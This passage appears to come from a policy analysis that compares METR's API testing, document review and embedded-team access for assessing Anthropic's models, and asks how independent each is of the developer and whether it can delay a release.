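| Choice of questions | Tester, within the limits of access | Anthropic made the claims; METR chose what to examine | METR, across Anthropic's risks and practices |
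| Evidence | Mainly the tester's own | Mainly Anthropic's | Anthropic's records, and METR's own work where it can test |
| Publication | Often needs the developer's approval | Anthropic had a veto in at least one case but didn't use it | No veto, but Anthropic can redact some information |
| Selection and payment | The developer selects; some testers accept payment | Anthropic selected METR, which takes no payment for risk assessments | Same as for the document review |
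| Power to delay a release | None | None | None announced |
| Classification | Spot audit, though a genuine success can stand on its own | Spot audit of the developer's argument | Closest to an independent check |

The evidence from the API test is largely independent of the developer because the tester produces most of it. But the test is a spot audit because the tester can cover so little. If the model fails a task, the tester usually has to rely on the developer for any stronger claim about what the model can't do.

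A document review can cover far more, but METR had to accept most of the underlying results without verifying them. METR's conclusion about the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 had some independent support because it could also draw on its own tests.

An embedded team can both review how the company tested a model and rerun part of the test. When METR does both, its conclusion could be an independent check even though Anthropic provides the office and the computers. METR is doing a document review, with better access to the documents, if it only reads Anthropic's results.

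None of the three gives the outsider a known right to delay a release. Outsiders can still influence one, and Brundage and colleagues cite problems that UK AISI and CAISI found and developers fixed before launch. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo Research couldn't give a formal assessment of it. Apollo's doubts would have carried more weight if the release had to wait for an assessment, even if Apollo had received no extra time, tokens or access.
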